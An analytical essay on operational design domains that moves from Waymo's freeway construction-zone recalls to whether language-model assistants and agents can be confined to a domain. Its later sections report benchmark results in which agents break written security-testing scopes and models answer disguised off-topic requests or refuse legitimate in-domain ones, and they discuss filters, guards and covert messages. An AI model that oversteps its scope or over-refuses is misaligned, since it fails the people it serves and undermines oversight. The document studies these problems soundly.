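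The events also came in groups, five on one day in Phoenix and seven on one day in the Bay Area. Waymo did not say whether the cars in each group entered the same closure. If they did, a rule like the one Koopman and Widen suggest, which keeps robotaxis off a road where another has just got stuck, might have prevented most of the entries. The rule could have worked only if someone had noticed that the first car was in the wrong place. The power cut of December 2025 likewise affected many cars at once.

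### California's freeway restriction and the November recalls

The next reported events began on 1 October, 14 weeks after Waymo started to resume freeway driving. According to Rivers's account of the recall documents, there were eight closed-lane incidents between then and 6 November. That day, Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", Wilkins reports. On 9 November, three more cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed.

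News reports give different dates for the event that prompted California to act. A spokesperson for the state's DMV told the Associated Press that three cars had entered a construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November (*California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on 17 November, places the event "last week", which fits 9 November better. There may have been two events with three cars each, or one event with a wrong date. If the cars entered Route 101 on 5 November, they did so before an update installed the next day, so the event is not evidence against that update. But the three entries that Waymo itself dated to 9 November show that the update did not solve the problem.

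Another car tried to pass a traffic break, in which police drive slowly ahead of traffic to hold it back. The car drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked it, Rivers reports.

On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo from operating driverless cars on the state's freeways. It called the practice an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. According to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), the order applies to the company's deployment and driverless-testing permits. It therefore appears to still allow tests with a human driver on board.

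Waymo then paused freeway trips across the country. It had offered them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Potter puts the total at 15 metropolitan areas and notes that this was the second halt to freeway rides in California in 2026 (*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

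On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and the other for police officers and emergency workers who direct traffic by hand. The second recall followed a collision. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the car had followed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had already finished updating the software for this problem on 6 November.

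Each recall covered 4,488 vehicles, according to Rivers. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that gave 3,871. That is the number in the June recall, so the report may have reused the older figure. The different recalls largely cover the same cars, so adding their totals would count many cars more than once.

As of 30 November, Waymo still had no final remedy for closed freeway lanes. The DMV's restriction will stay in place until the company shows that it has taken effective corrective action.

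### Were the conditions outside the ODD?

Each condition may have been outside the ODD, inside it but mishandled by the car, or missing from the environment model because engineers never considered it. Waymo's filings on the flood and the spring construction zones do not quote its ODD, so outsiders have to infer which explanation applies.

| Event | Most plausible explanation | What remains unclear |
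|---|---|---|
| Flooded road in San Antonio | Engineers had considered flooding, because the software detected the water and slowed the car, but the response was wrong | Whether the ODD allowed water of that depth |
| Closed ramps in Phoenix | The construction zones were outside the ODD, and the cars did not recognise the signs | Whether Waymo had data about these planned closures |
| Coned-off lanes in the Bay Area in May | The cars missed the closure, or detected it and gave priority to something else | Which explanation applies to each of the seven cars |
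| Closed lanes in October and November | Waymo knew about the problem from the spring events | Why the June software did not prevent it |
| Traffic break | The car did not recognise the break or responded wrongly | Whether engineers had included traffic breaks in the model |
| Officer hidden from view | Officers' signals were inside the ODD, because the car obeyed at first | Whether engineers had considered an officer who disappears from view |

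Even the wording of the ODD might not settle whether a closed lane falls inside it. If an ODD permits "freeways" and does not mention closures, a closed lane could count as inside because it is physically part of a freeway, or outside because ordinary traffic may not use it. Waymo's June remedy makes sense under either reading, because it was meant both to keep cars out of construction zones and to slow them down inside one.

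In most of these cases, engineers already knew about the condition, but the car failed to recognise it or responded badly. The standard taxonomies include roadworks, and DRIVE PILOT handed control back to the driver at construction sites in 2024. The closed-lane events therefore give little support to the idea that the main danger comes from attributes missing from the taxonomy. The sample is biased, though, because a company can only file a recall for a defect that someone has identified.

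### How well restriction works as a remedy

A company that owns its fleet can restrict the ODD quickly. Waymo excluded roads at risk of flooding on the day of the San Antonio event. It stopped freeway driving one day after the Bay Area events, but the new software took another four weeks. A restriction can also work before anyone knows the cause of a problem. In May, Waymo kept its cars off freeways to give itself time to find out what had gone wrong.

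Problems arose when Waymo replaced broad restrictions with narrower ones. A ban on freeways is easy to implement because the car's map shows which roads are freeways. A ban on closed freeway lanes is harder, because the car must detect signs and cones or receive notice of the closure. The mitigations that followed the Phoenix events addressed freeway closures, but in May cars entered construction zones in another way, by driving between cones. In the autumn, cars entered closed lanes despite the June software.

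If The American Bazaar is right that the April restriction covered only Phoenix, the restricted area was also too small. The software was not specific to Phoenix, and freeways elsewhere have roadworks too. Restricting service only where a fault first appears makes sense if the cause is local, such as an error in that city's map. Until engineers know the cause, it is safer to assume that every car has the fault.

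Waymo dealt with stopped school buses by changing its software. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) says that its cars stopped for buses with flashing red lights but sometimes drove on before the lights went off. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo deployed the update. The company could have kept its cars away from school-bus routes at the start and end of the school day while it tested the fix, though this would have somewhat reduced its service.

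Koopman counts three problems, floods, school buses and construction zones, for which a quick fix was followed by further incidents and a recall. The criticism applies to restrictions as well as software, since Waymo used both. It is strongest for construction zones, where the filings give dates for the restrictions, the fixes and the later events.

A broad restriction has drawbacks that the filings do not measure. Passengers who can no longer take a robotaxi on the freeway may take city streets instead, where there are more pedestrians and junctions, or may drive themselves on the freeway. The restriction removes the danger of robotaxis in freeway construction zones, but its effect on total injuries depends on how people travel instead.

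### How much evidence would justify lifting the restriction

Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes at least 11 times in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, or about once every 3.6 days. To show with 95% confidence that a new remedy has cut that rate by 90%, Waymo would need about 109 days without an event, assuming that events are independent and the amount of freeway driving stays the same. It would probably need longer because the events tend to come in groups.

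The first October event came 98 days after the June resumption. If no car entered a closed lane during that time, the service went nearly the required length without an event and then had 11 in less than six weeks. The amount of freeway driving, the number of roadworks or the software may have changed in the meantime. Cars may also have entered closed lanes during the summer without Waymo listing those events in the November filing. Without monthly freeway mileage, nobody outside the company can tell whether the June remedy worked for a while or the cars had simply not yet met the conditions in which it fails.

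Waymo can test more directly by placing cones and signs on a closed track, or by simulating the lanes that its cars entered. This would take much less time, and engineers could repeat each layout with many small changes. But these tests cover only the layouts that engineers choose to try. Road crews arrange cones in many ways, and the cars entered construction zones in two different ways within six weeks. A track test would therefore complement a long period without events but could not fully replace it.

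### Adding freeways to the domain

Waymo first offered freeway rides to the public in November 2025, in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles, according to CyberGuy's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*. The first construction-zone event in the June filing came five months later. Kusano and colleagues' data end in January 2025, so the study's favourable results do not show how safe the public freeway service is.

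Freeways are easier to model than city streets partly because they ban pedestrians, but construction zones put people on foot back on the road, next to much faster traffic. With the same reaction time and braking as the shuttle, a car going 65 mph on a dry road needs about 85 m to stop, while the shuttle needs 7.5 m at its lower speed.

This undermines Krook and colleagues' motorway figures, which allow one failure in a hundred encounters with pedestrians on the assumption that a car encounters one only once in ten million hours. Suppose a robotaxi enters a closed lane once in 10,000 hours of freeway driving and finds a worker in its path on one entry in ten. It then encounters a person on foot once in 100,000 hours, and to stay within the same target it can fail in only one in 10,000 encounters. The assumed encounter rate was meant to describe the road, but it also depends on how well the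 car stays out of closed lanes.

The 25,000 extra test miles that California now requires for a new type of road may not reveal a problem like cars entering closed freeway lanes. Waymo has not published how often its cars do this per freeway mile. If it happened once in a million miles, a 25,000-mile test would have about a 1 in 40 chance of including a case. A fleet that drives a million freeway miles a week would have about one case a week.

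A company could add freeways gradually, starting with roads and hours for which the highway authority has no planned closures, and keeping its cars off a freeway whenever that information is missing or out of date. Waymo's June measures were a step towards this, since they included better identification of planned construction zones. A schedule based on planned closures would have excluded the ones in Phoenix if the authority's data were accurate. But police can start a traffic break at any time, so the cars would still have to recognise one and stay behind it.

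## Can a general-purpose AI model be given an operational design domain?

Waymo could bar its cars from freeways within a day because their maps show which roads are freeways. It is harder to say what a general-purpose AI model should avoid. Such a model can perform many tasks, from drafting contracts to answering medical questions, and people use it in ways its developer never specified.

A hypothetical online shop uses one of these models to handle refunds by chat. The model reads each customer's messages, looks up the order, decides whether the shop's rules allow a refund, instructs the payment software and writes a reply. The shop can describe this job in a sentence, but the model could also do thousands of other jobs.

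### Khlaaf's domain for each use

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that general models have too many applications for anyone to assess their risks without a defined operating envelope. She draws a comparison with aviation, where authorities approve a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no standard assessment for a generic vehicle. A company that deploys a general model in several fields should therefore assess each intended use separately.

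She proposes an ODD with five categories to organise these assessments. One of her examples is a neural network that classifies images of skin cancer.

| Category | What it covers | Entry for the skin-cancer classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Application or domain | The field of use, such as law, finance or health | Human health |
| Users and agents | Everyone with a role, including data labellers and the people whom the model assesses | End user |
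| Vector | The part of the system through which the harm arises | Training data |
| Protected characteristics | Age, disability, language, race and so on | Race |
| Assets | What the organisation has to protect, such as data, money and computing power | Data |

The hazard in this example is that the training images represent some groups of people poorly. It causes harm when someone uses the classifier on non-white skin and it misses a cancer or labels it benign. Khlaaf rates the hazard 2B, meaning critical in severity and probable in frequency. The developer might add images of darker skin, and would then rate the hazard again, repeating the process until no unacceptable risk remains.

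The same categories would help the shop. Language is a protected characteristic, so an assessor would ask what happens to customers who write poor English. The assistant might follow the refund rules exactly and still turn these customers away more often, because they explain their problem less clearly. Khlaaf stresses that a safety assessment must include harm from systems that do what their developers intended.

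Her ODD is very different from SAE International's, in which each attribute has a limit and a vehicle is either inside or outside the domain. Listing race prompts the assessor to look for hazards connected with it, but does not restrict the classifier to patients of certain races. A developer could turn the entry into a limit by refusing images of skin tones that are rare in the training data, but patients with those skin tones would then lose the service.

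An ODD of this kind is a checklist for finding hazards and does not supply the assumptions for a proof. Khlaaf also thinks that formal verification does not transfer to machine learning, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. She leaves estimating likelihoods, including the "probable" in the rating, to other work. Even for one application, her lists produce more than 5,000 combinations of user, vector, characteristic and asset to check.

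### Guards and micro-ODDs

If a system has run for 1,000 hours without failing and engineers know nothing else about it, it has only about a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without failing. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, conclude that testing cannot establish the very low failure rates that critical systems need. Engineers also have to understand how each critical component works, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for neural networks. They would therefore trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with guards, simpler programs that can override it.

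A guard in a vehicle must also perceive the surroundings. A conventional radar guard can detect an obstruction but cannot identify it, so it may brake hard for a cardboard box. A neural network could recognise the box, but the guard would contain a kind of component engineers do not understand.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest dividing the driving task into micro-ODDs, each with its own conventional guard. In slow traffic, a forward-looking radar would trigger emergency braking. On a highway, a guard would use cameras, without AI, to look further ahead and would slow the car. A detector would identify which micro-ODD the car is in and switch on the matching guard. The detector needs strong evidence of its own, but they expect its task to be fairly simple. The car can still drive in all the micro-ODDs, so engineers simplify each guard's environment without restricting the service. They have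 not tested the design.

Another of their examples shows how a guard can rely too much on a domain. A car on a freeway detects a bicycle, and a second program overrides the detection because freeways ban bicycles. But the ban is only a declared boundary, and if a cyclist has ridden onto the freeway anyway, the override removes a real person from the car's model of the road.

For language models, Bloomfield and Rushby make the same distinction as Khlaaf between an application and the model underneath it. Engineers can work out the hazards of an application from its function and its environment. For example, the refund assistant might pay the wrong person, reveal a customer's address or send an insulting reply. The hazards of the model itself depend on everything that anyone might build with it.

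The same difference affects the guards. A lender using a language model could rerun each decision with the applicant's race changed and compare the results. A guard for the bare model has no such specific task to check. If someone asks for help rewriting a text, the guard cannot distinguish a non-native speaker who wants better grammar from a student who is hiding plagiarism. A more capable guard would not help if the request looks the same in both cases.

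Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend that model developers provide programming interfaces and "hooks" to which application builders can attach their own guards. A guard does not have to follow the model's reasoning. If the model writes a schedule or a piece of software, for example, a conventional tool can check the result. Bloomfield and Rushby consider guards infeasible for future systems that match or exceed people at most tasks, because nobody can identify the hazards in advance. They would instead try to align the goals of such systems with human interests.

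### An ODD inside a probabilistic contract

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, make the ODD part of a contract for language-model agents, which are models that act through software tools or robots. They argue that no single check can make an agent safe, because the necessary information becomes available at different times. Their design has three layers:

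- The user layer checks the agent's plan against its instructions and the organisation's policies before anything happens.
- The operational layer checks whether the current state of the world is inside the ODD.
- The functional layer enforces limits on speed, force and distance while the agent acts.

Each layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption. Unlike an ordinary safety contract, each guarantee holds only with a certain probability.

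Their worked example is a care-home robot that has to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18. The operational layer blocks the visit to Room 15 because a clinical procedure is under way. It lets the robot use a dim corridor to Room 12, but only below a set speed. The ODD has five dimensions: the physical surroundings, what the sensors can perceive, the context (such as the time of day), the organisation's rules, and social norms such as privacy. A robot that can physically cross a crowded corridor may therefore be outside its ODD if the rules forbid it to be there at that hour.

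Bensalem and colleagues illustrate the calculation with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92 for the three guarantees. Without any knowledge of how the failures overlap, the probability that all three hold is at least

0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2 = 0.77

If the checks in each layer also make the next layer more reliable, the estimate improves. With 0.94 for the operational layer once the user layer's guarantee holds, and 0.96 for the functional layer once both others hold, it is

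0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 = 0.857

At least one guarantee would still fail on about one task in seven. The figures are illustrative, and the 0.90 assumes a purpose-built ODD checker that nobody is trying to fool. Estimating the real probabilities is an open problem, partly because standard statistical bounds require independence, and each step an agent takes depends on earlier ones.

### A domain for the refund assistant

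The care home is a convenient example because its rooms, light levels and visiting hours are easy to define. The refund assistant has no physical surroundings, so its ODD would consist of other conditions.

| Condition in the assistant's domain | Can software check it? |
|---|---|
| The customer has logged in and owns the order | Yes, in the shop's records |
| The order is at most 30 days old | Yes, in the shop's records |
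| The refund is at most €100 | Yes, before payment |
| The messages are in English | Usually, with a classifier that sometimes makes mistakes |
| The customer is asking about a refund | Only by interpreting the messages |
| The goods really arrived damaged | Not from the conversation alone |

Software can reliably check conditions on records and actions. These fit the contextual and organisational dimensions of Bensalem and colleagues' ODD, so part of it carries over from robots to software. Conditions on what customers write are much harder to check.

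One reason is that language has no obvious unit of distance. Rain of 2.6 mm per hour is just over the driverless shuttle's limit of 2.5, and engineers can add a margin. But "refund both orders" and "refund neither order" differ only slightly in wording and mean opposite things, while "I want my money back" means much the same as "please refund me" in different words. Bensalem and colleagues would like contracts to weaken gradually when an assumption fails by a small amount. They acknowledge that this requires a measure of distance, and that no suitable one yet exists for the meanings language models handle.

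The shop can avoid part of this problem by limiting what the assistant does instead of what customers may write. Suppose the payment software never refunds more than €100 on an order or €5,000 in a day. The shop then cannot lose more than €5,000 a day through refunds, whatever customers type or the model decides. Engineers can prove, without any assumption about language, that this enforced boundary holds if the payment software and the order records work correctly.

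It also does not cover the assistant's replies. A customer with a faulty heater might ask whether it is safe to use until the refund arrives, and a wrong answer could lead to a fire.

### World models in guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework that would in principle extend to such replies. It combines a safety specification, a verifier and a world model, the paper's term for an environment model. The world model must include every future effect of the AI system that matters to the specification and, where possible, should be over-approximate.

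The world model only has to describe the world in as much detail as the specification and the context of use require. To verify an AI system that translates programs from one language to another, engineers need to model the programs' inputs and what an attacker can do, whereas to verify one that diagnoses illness, they need to model the human body.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0 to level 5 by how much safety they would provide. At level 0, the assumptions about the world are only implicit in the training data. Level 1 is a learned simulator that nobody can inspect. At level 3, human experts have audited the whole model. At level 4, mathematicians have proved that the model is a sound simplification of physical laws. Level 5 has no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world. The refund limit comes close to level 5, since it assumes nothing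 about the customers.

Dalrymple and colleagues give an example at the other extreme, a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm can depend on all kinds of facts about the person and the situation, so the world model would have to be very detailed. The developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but would then need a reliable way to extract the chatbot's beliefs.

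### People in the world model

The world model must often include people. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both accurate and easy to inspect. They suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the verifier to check them all, as engineers can do with pedestrians.

This works for pedestrians because they can only move so fast. It is much less clear what limits a person's reaction to a message. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by one of the paper's co-authors, asks how anyone could over-approximate human psychology. A world model that allows every reaction would be sound but useless, because any message might lead someone to do something dangerous, so none would pass. If engineers rule some reactions out, they need evidence that people will not react in those ways. That evidence is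 harder to get than it is for the shuttle, whose engineers can count how often pedestrians leap into the road.

Another commenter there complains that when advocates discuss whether the approach is feasible, they confine it to well-understood closed domains, "excluding e.g. natural language", but when they argue that it is important, they call for rigorous guarantees for current or near-future AI. The commenter also calls it "risible" to claim that useful over-approximations are feasible at all. This scepticism seems justified for guarantees about how a message affects its reader. But it goes too far for systems such as the refund assistant, because the refund limit holds whatever anyone writes.

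### Does the world model match the world?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the framework only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality closely enough. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, adds that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to complete sets of symbolic rules, and that accurate models and data are hard to obtain. A commenter on Dickson's post replies that engineers can design systems to be verifiable instead of trying to verify arbitrary ones. Restricting an ODD follows the same idea, but it requires control over the design, which engineers don't have over the shop's customers.

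Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system that they have proved safe for n steps will really be safe with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

For ε = 0.001, this is 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000. In the reply to critics, the co-author therefore suggests verifying a system for a limited period, then requiring it to pass verification again or shut down. This helps, but ε has to come from evidence about the real world, so Hatfield-Dodds's objection still applies.

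They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, it must be possible to model the world accurately enough to verify that system. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a dangerous plan needs only one course of action that works, while a proof of safety has to rule out every harmful one. The system's model of the world may also be inside a neural network that nobody can inspect.

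Their best reply is that every approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world, and that in a world model they are at least written down. If the refund assistant's model includes an assumption such as "the order records are correct," the shop knows what to check.

Some later work has moved towards narrower domains. The co-author's reply to critics proposes safety specifications that name forbidden states for a particular context, without trying to capture all human preferences. Dalrymple also led a research programme at ARIA, a British government research agency, which originally planned to use advanced AI to help experts build mathematical models of complex real-world processes. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that the agency has shifted its efforts away from this modelling work and moved the programme's applications from systems that control physical equipment towards cybersecurity.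 ARIA now funds eight cybersecurity projects.

Software is an easier environment to model than a hospital or a town, because people have already written its rules down as code. But ARIA's programme also intends its tools for broader domains. The theoretical part of its *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis v2* is about how to expand the types of systems that people can model formally.

### Restricting a product whose selling point is generality

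A town that buys a driverless shuttle wants it to run on one route, so the town loses little by accepting a narrow ODD. But customers often choose a general-purpose model because it can handle requests that nobody planned for. One commenter on the reply to critics asks what share of economically valuable work would remain if people used advanced AI only for tasks they can formally verify. The commenter gives no estimate, and the answer will change as verification tools improve.

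The shop could limit the model behind its refund assistant to five decisions: approve, refuse, ask for the order number, ask for a photograph, or pass the case to an employee. The shop's own software would then send a fixed message for each decision. Engineers could check all five messages in advance, and the assistant could no longer give bad advice about a heater. But it also could not answer unusual questions, and the shop may have wanted a language model in order to answer them.

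The co-author's reply to critics describes an even tighter restriction for dangerous systems. If a proof shows that a solution is correct and unique, the AI can only give that solution or decline. It then controls at most one bit of information, which leaves little room to hide a message in its answer. By comparison, a model choosing among five refund decisions controls about 2.3 bits each time.

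A general assistant for the public has no single task that it could be restricted to in this way. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a general tool needs stronger assurance than any one application because it handles more requests. Suppose a model fails dangerously once in a million requests. An application with 10,000 requests a day would have such a failure about once every 100 days. If 1,000 applications of that size used the same model, there would be about ten such failures a day. A narrow ODD for each application would reduce this total only if it removed the requests that cause the failures or stopped the failures from doing harm.

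### Abilities outside the domain

Restricting the refund assistant's use does not remove the model's other abilities, so it may still be very good at writing malicious code if a customer talks it into doing so. Unlike heavy rain and the other conditions excluded from the shuttle's domain, a customer or the model itself might look for ways around the boundary.

The shop can withhold tools, such as access to a system that runs programs. The assistant then cannot run the malicious code, but it can still send the code to the customer as text. An instruction to discuss only refunds is a declared boundary, and whether agents follow such instructions has to be measured. A separate filter on the replies is closer to an enforced boundary, but it can make mistakes because it has to interpret language.

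A more thorough method is to restrict what the model learns. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an AI system that would help construct the proofs their framework needs. It would learn only from mathematics and computer science, and could act only by adding statements to a library after a proof checker accepts them. They expect it to have no significant knowledge of the world outside these fields, which would limit its scope for seeking power. This approach narrows the system's abilities as well as its use. It suits a theorem prover, but a refund assistant has to understand ordinary customers, and training on ordinary language brings in much of the knowledge the developer wanted to exclude.

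### Should the application or the model have the ODD?

The strongest reply to these objections is that the ODD should belong to the deployed application rather than the model. SAE International already assigns an ODD to a driving automation system or one of its features, never to an engine or a camera by itself. The shop would likewise define an ODD for its refund service, which includes the model as one component. This fits Khlaaf's separate assessment for each use and the guards that Bloomfield and Rushby want application builders to add.

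It also shows what the shop has to recheck when the model changes. Bensalem and colleagues note that a contract keeps its structure after a change of model, but its probabilities no longer hold. If the shop replaces its model, the proof of the refund limit still holds because it never depended on the model, but the shop has to redo any measurement of how often the assistant gives bad advice.

However, an ODD for the refund service does not cover every risk from the model. Someone else can use the same model for a cyberattack, and a thief can copy it without the shop's guards. Khlaaf's comparison with aircraft is incomplete here. Aviation authorities certify engines separately from the aircraft that use them, and a general-purpose model arguably needs a similar separate examination.

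The EU AI Act of 2024 has rules for both levels. Its rules for AI systems depend heavily on their intended purpose, which is the closest thing in the Act to an ODD. The intended purpose is the use that the provider specifies, including its context and conditions. Providers of high-risk systems also have to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. If another company gives a general-purpose system a new, high-risk purpose, that company takes on the provider's duties. But an intended purpose can be described in words, without the kind of software-testable conditions that set many of the limits in a vehicle's ODD.

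The Act's rules for general-purpose models apply whatever the model's eventual use. As Bloomfield and Rushby summarise them, developers have to meet transparency requirements, and those whose models pose a "systemic risk" also have to evaluate the models, test them against attacks, report serious incidents and ensure cybersecurity. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that place it in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, regardless of where the model is used.

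Bloomfield and Rushby expect the rules for general-purpose models to do more good than most other government measures on AI. But they would prefer developers to argue for the safety of each system individually rather than follow the codes of practice that the Act allows, because other industries have learned that hazards depend on the specific system and its environment. The shop could write such an argument for its refund assistant. The model's developer would find this much harder, because it does not know most of the environments where people will use the model.

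## Do language-model agents stay inside the domain they are given?

The online shop can write an ODD for its refund assistant, but it also has to keep the assistant inside that ODD. The shop can tell the model what it is for, filter the messages that go in and out, or limit the tools and data the model can access.

| Method | Example for the refund assistant | Kind of boundary |
|---|---|---|
| State the purpose | An instruction to discuss only refunds | Declared |
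| Filter messages | A second model blocks off-topic questions and unsuitable replies | Enforced by separate software, but the filter has to guess what a message means |
| Limit tools and data | The payment software rejects any refund above €100 | Enforced, if the check is correct and there is no other way to pay |

The first method relies on a system prompt, which is text the model receives before the customer's first message. No other software checks whether the model follows this prompt. The model therefore both handles requests and decides which ones are in scope, much like a vehicle whose ODD monitor relies on the same cameras as its driving software.

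A filter can stop a message whatever the main model does, but it makes two kinds of mistake. If it blocks 95% of off-topic messages and 2% of proper ones, then on a day with 100 off-topic messages and 9,900 proper ones, it lets through 5 off-topic messages and blocks 198 proper ones.

AI developers also use safeguards of this kind. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model with two names. Fable is open to everyone and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as the previous model's. If they are, many of the earlier blocks probably stopped harmless requests.

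### How well instructions work on their own

Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, tested 20 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, including one for a bank and one for medical appointments. Each prompt gave the assistant a role, permitted and forbidden behaviour, and a fallback reply for anything outside its domain. The assistants then received three kinds of request:

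- **In-domain questions.** ChatGPT-5 wrote 50 for each assistant, and three people had to agree that each question belonged to the assistant's domain.
- **Plain off-topic questions.** These were 3,351 factual multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.
- **Disguised off-topic questions.** A language model reworded the MMLU questions to look as if they belonged to the assistant's domain, without changing what they asked.

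The tests were in English, Chinese and Hindi. The table gives English results for some of the open-weight models, followed by three closed models that Lei and colleagues also tested.

| Model | In-domain accepted | Plain off-topic refused | Disguised off-topic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 99.3% | 80.4% | 35.8% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
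| Gemma-3 (27B) | 73.7% | 94.2% | 18.2% |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| Mean of the 12 open-weight models in the main comparison | 88.2% | 69.7% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5 (closed) | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (closed) | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed) | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |

Most open-weight models could do the job they were given but could not reliably recognise disguised requests that fell outside it. The best closed models did much better, although even Claude Opus 4.1 answered about one in 20 undisguised off-topic questions.

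Lei and colleagues combine the three rates into one score,

2AR/(A + R)

where A is the acceptance rate and R is the average of the two refusal rates. For Qwen-3 (235B), R is 64.0% and the score is 77.8%. That looks respectable for a model that answered 71% of the disguised questions. Their abstract names this model and Mistral (24B) as the strongest, but their detailed results include a higher score. A version of Qwen-3 (30B) that reasons before it answers scored 88.6%. It refused 93% of the disguised questions, but it also turned away 18% of the in-domain ones. Reasoning did not help every model. With reasoning, Qwen-3 (32B) refused only 38% of plain off-topic questions, compared with 97% without it.

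The off-topic questions were harmless, and the shop might not care if its assistant answered one about chemistry. Lei and colleagues argue that an agent that answers a forbidden question, even a harmless one, has lost control, and that this warns of more serious failures. This is plausible, but refusal rates on exam questions do not measure how often the same model would break a refund rule.

The assistant's refusal corresponds to a shuttle detecting that it has left its ODD, and the fallback reply corresponds to the shuttle's minimal risk condition. The fallback reply causes the shop much less trouble than a stopped shuttle causes a town, because the customer can rephrase the question or ask for an employee. The shop can therefore accept more unnecessary refusals than a shuttle operator can accept unnecessary stops.

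### Reminding the model of its instructions

Lei and colleagues also tried adding a short reminder after each user message, such as an instruction to focus on the system prompt again. With that instruction, Llama-3.3 (70B) refused 85% of disguised questions instead of 4%, and still accepted 98% of in-domain ones. Qwen-3 (30B)'s refusal rate for disguised questions rose from 24% to 97%, with no loss of in-domain acceptance.

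The same reminder made other assistants reject many more in-domain questions. Gemma-3 (27B) accepted 37% of them in English, down from 74%, and Mistral (24B) accepted 19% in Hindi, down from 67%. A second version, which asked the model to restate the question in its simplest form before answering, generally had smaller effects. GPT-5 improved modestly with either reminder, from 63% to about 74%.

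A reminder is easy to add, so a developer should probably try one. But it is still an instruction, and its effect depends on the model and the language, so the developer has to measure that effect again after changing either.

### Tests of newer models

Results from 2026 suggest that newer models follow a single rule well but have trouble when several apply. For *Beyond Single-Policy*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) wrote policies for 30 invented companies and tested nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Five of the models made errors in 2.4% to 4.2% of cases when they handled one policy at a time. Their error rates rose to 15.9% to 49.3% when the same requirements applied together in one request, with GPT-5.5 having the lowest rate.

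Requests that fall only partly inside an assistant's domain are common. Liu and colleagues examined 1,000 cases from deployed chatbots and found that 48% involved more than one policy. A customer might ask the refund assistant for money back on a faulty heater and, in the same message, whether it is safe to use tonight. Unlike a vehicle, which is either inside its ODD or outside it, this message is partly inside the assistant's domain. The assistant has to answer only the refund question, and models often answered too much or too little in such cases.

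Liu and colleagues selected difficult combinations, so their error rates do not apply to ordinary traffic. When they had a model write test questions from the raw policies, the error rate on two models was only 4%, compared with 32% for their full method. On the other hand, the AI judge that marked the answers missed 30% of the errors people found. They also sent 90 test questions to three chatbots deployed by US cities, and the judge marked 44 of the answers as wrong.

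*Compass* (2026) covers fifteen models in eight industries and reports a "substantial asymmetry" similar to the one in OffTopicEval. The models handled more than 95% of permitted requests correctly but did much worse on forbidden ones.

These tests mostly concern what a model writes, whereas *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tests what agents do. Its 30 tasks involve security testing, in which the client sets a written scope specifying which systems and actions are off limits. In every task, the agent could reach the goal only by going outside the scope, so the correct behaviour was to stop. Eight models went outside it in an estimated 13% to 66% of runs. An AI judge identified many of these violations and tended to overcount, and correcting for this gives a range of 4% to 62%.

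More capable models were not consistently better or worse at staying in scope. Claude Opus 4.8 went out of scope in 30% of runs, and the somewhat less capable Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 66%. The model that went out of scope least often completed only 12% of the tasks even when no limits applied, so its limited ability may partly explain its low rate. Writing the scope as a formal document instead of a casual message made no consistent difference. Caldwell and colleagues therefore advise against relying on wording instead of technical containment.

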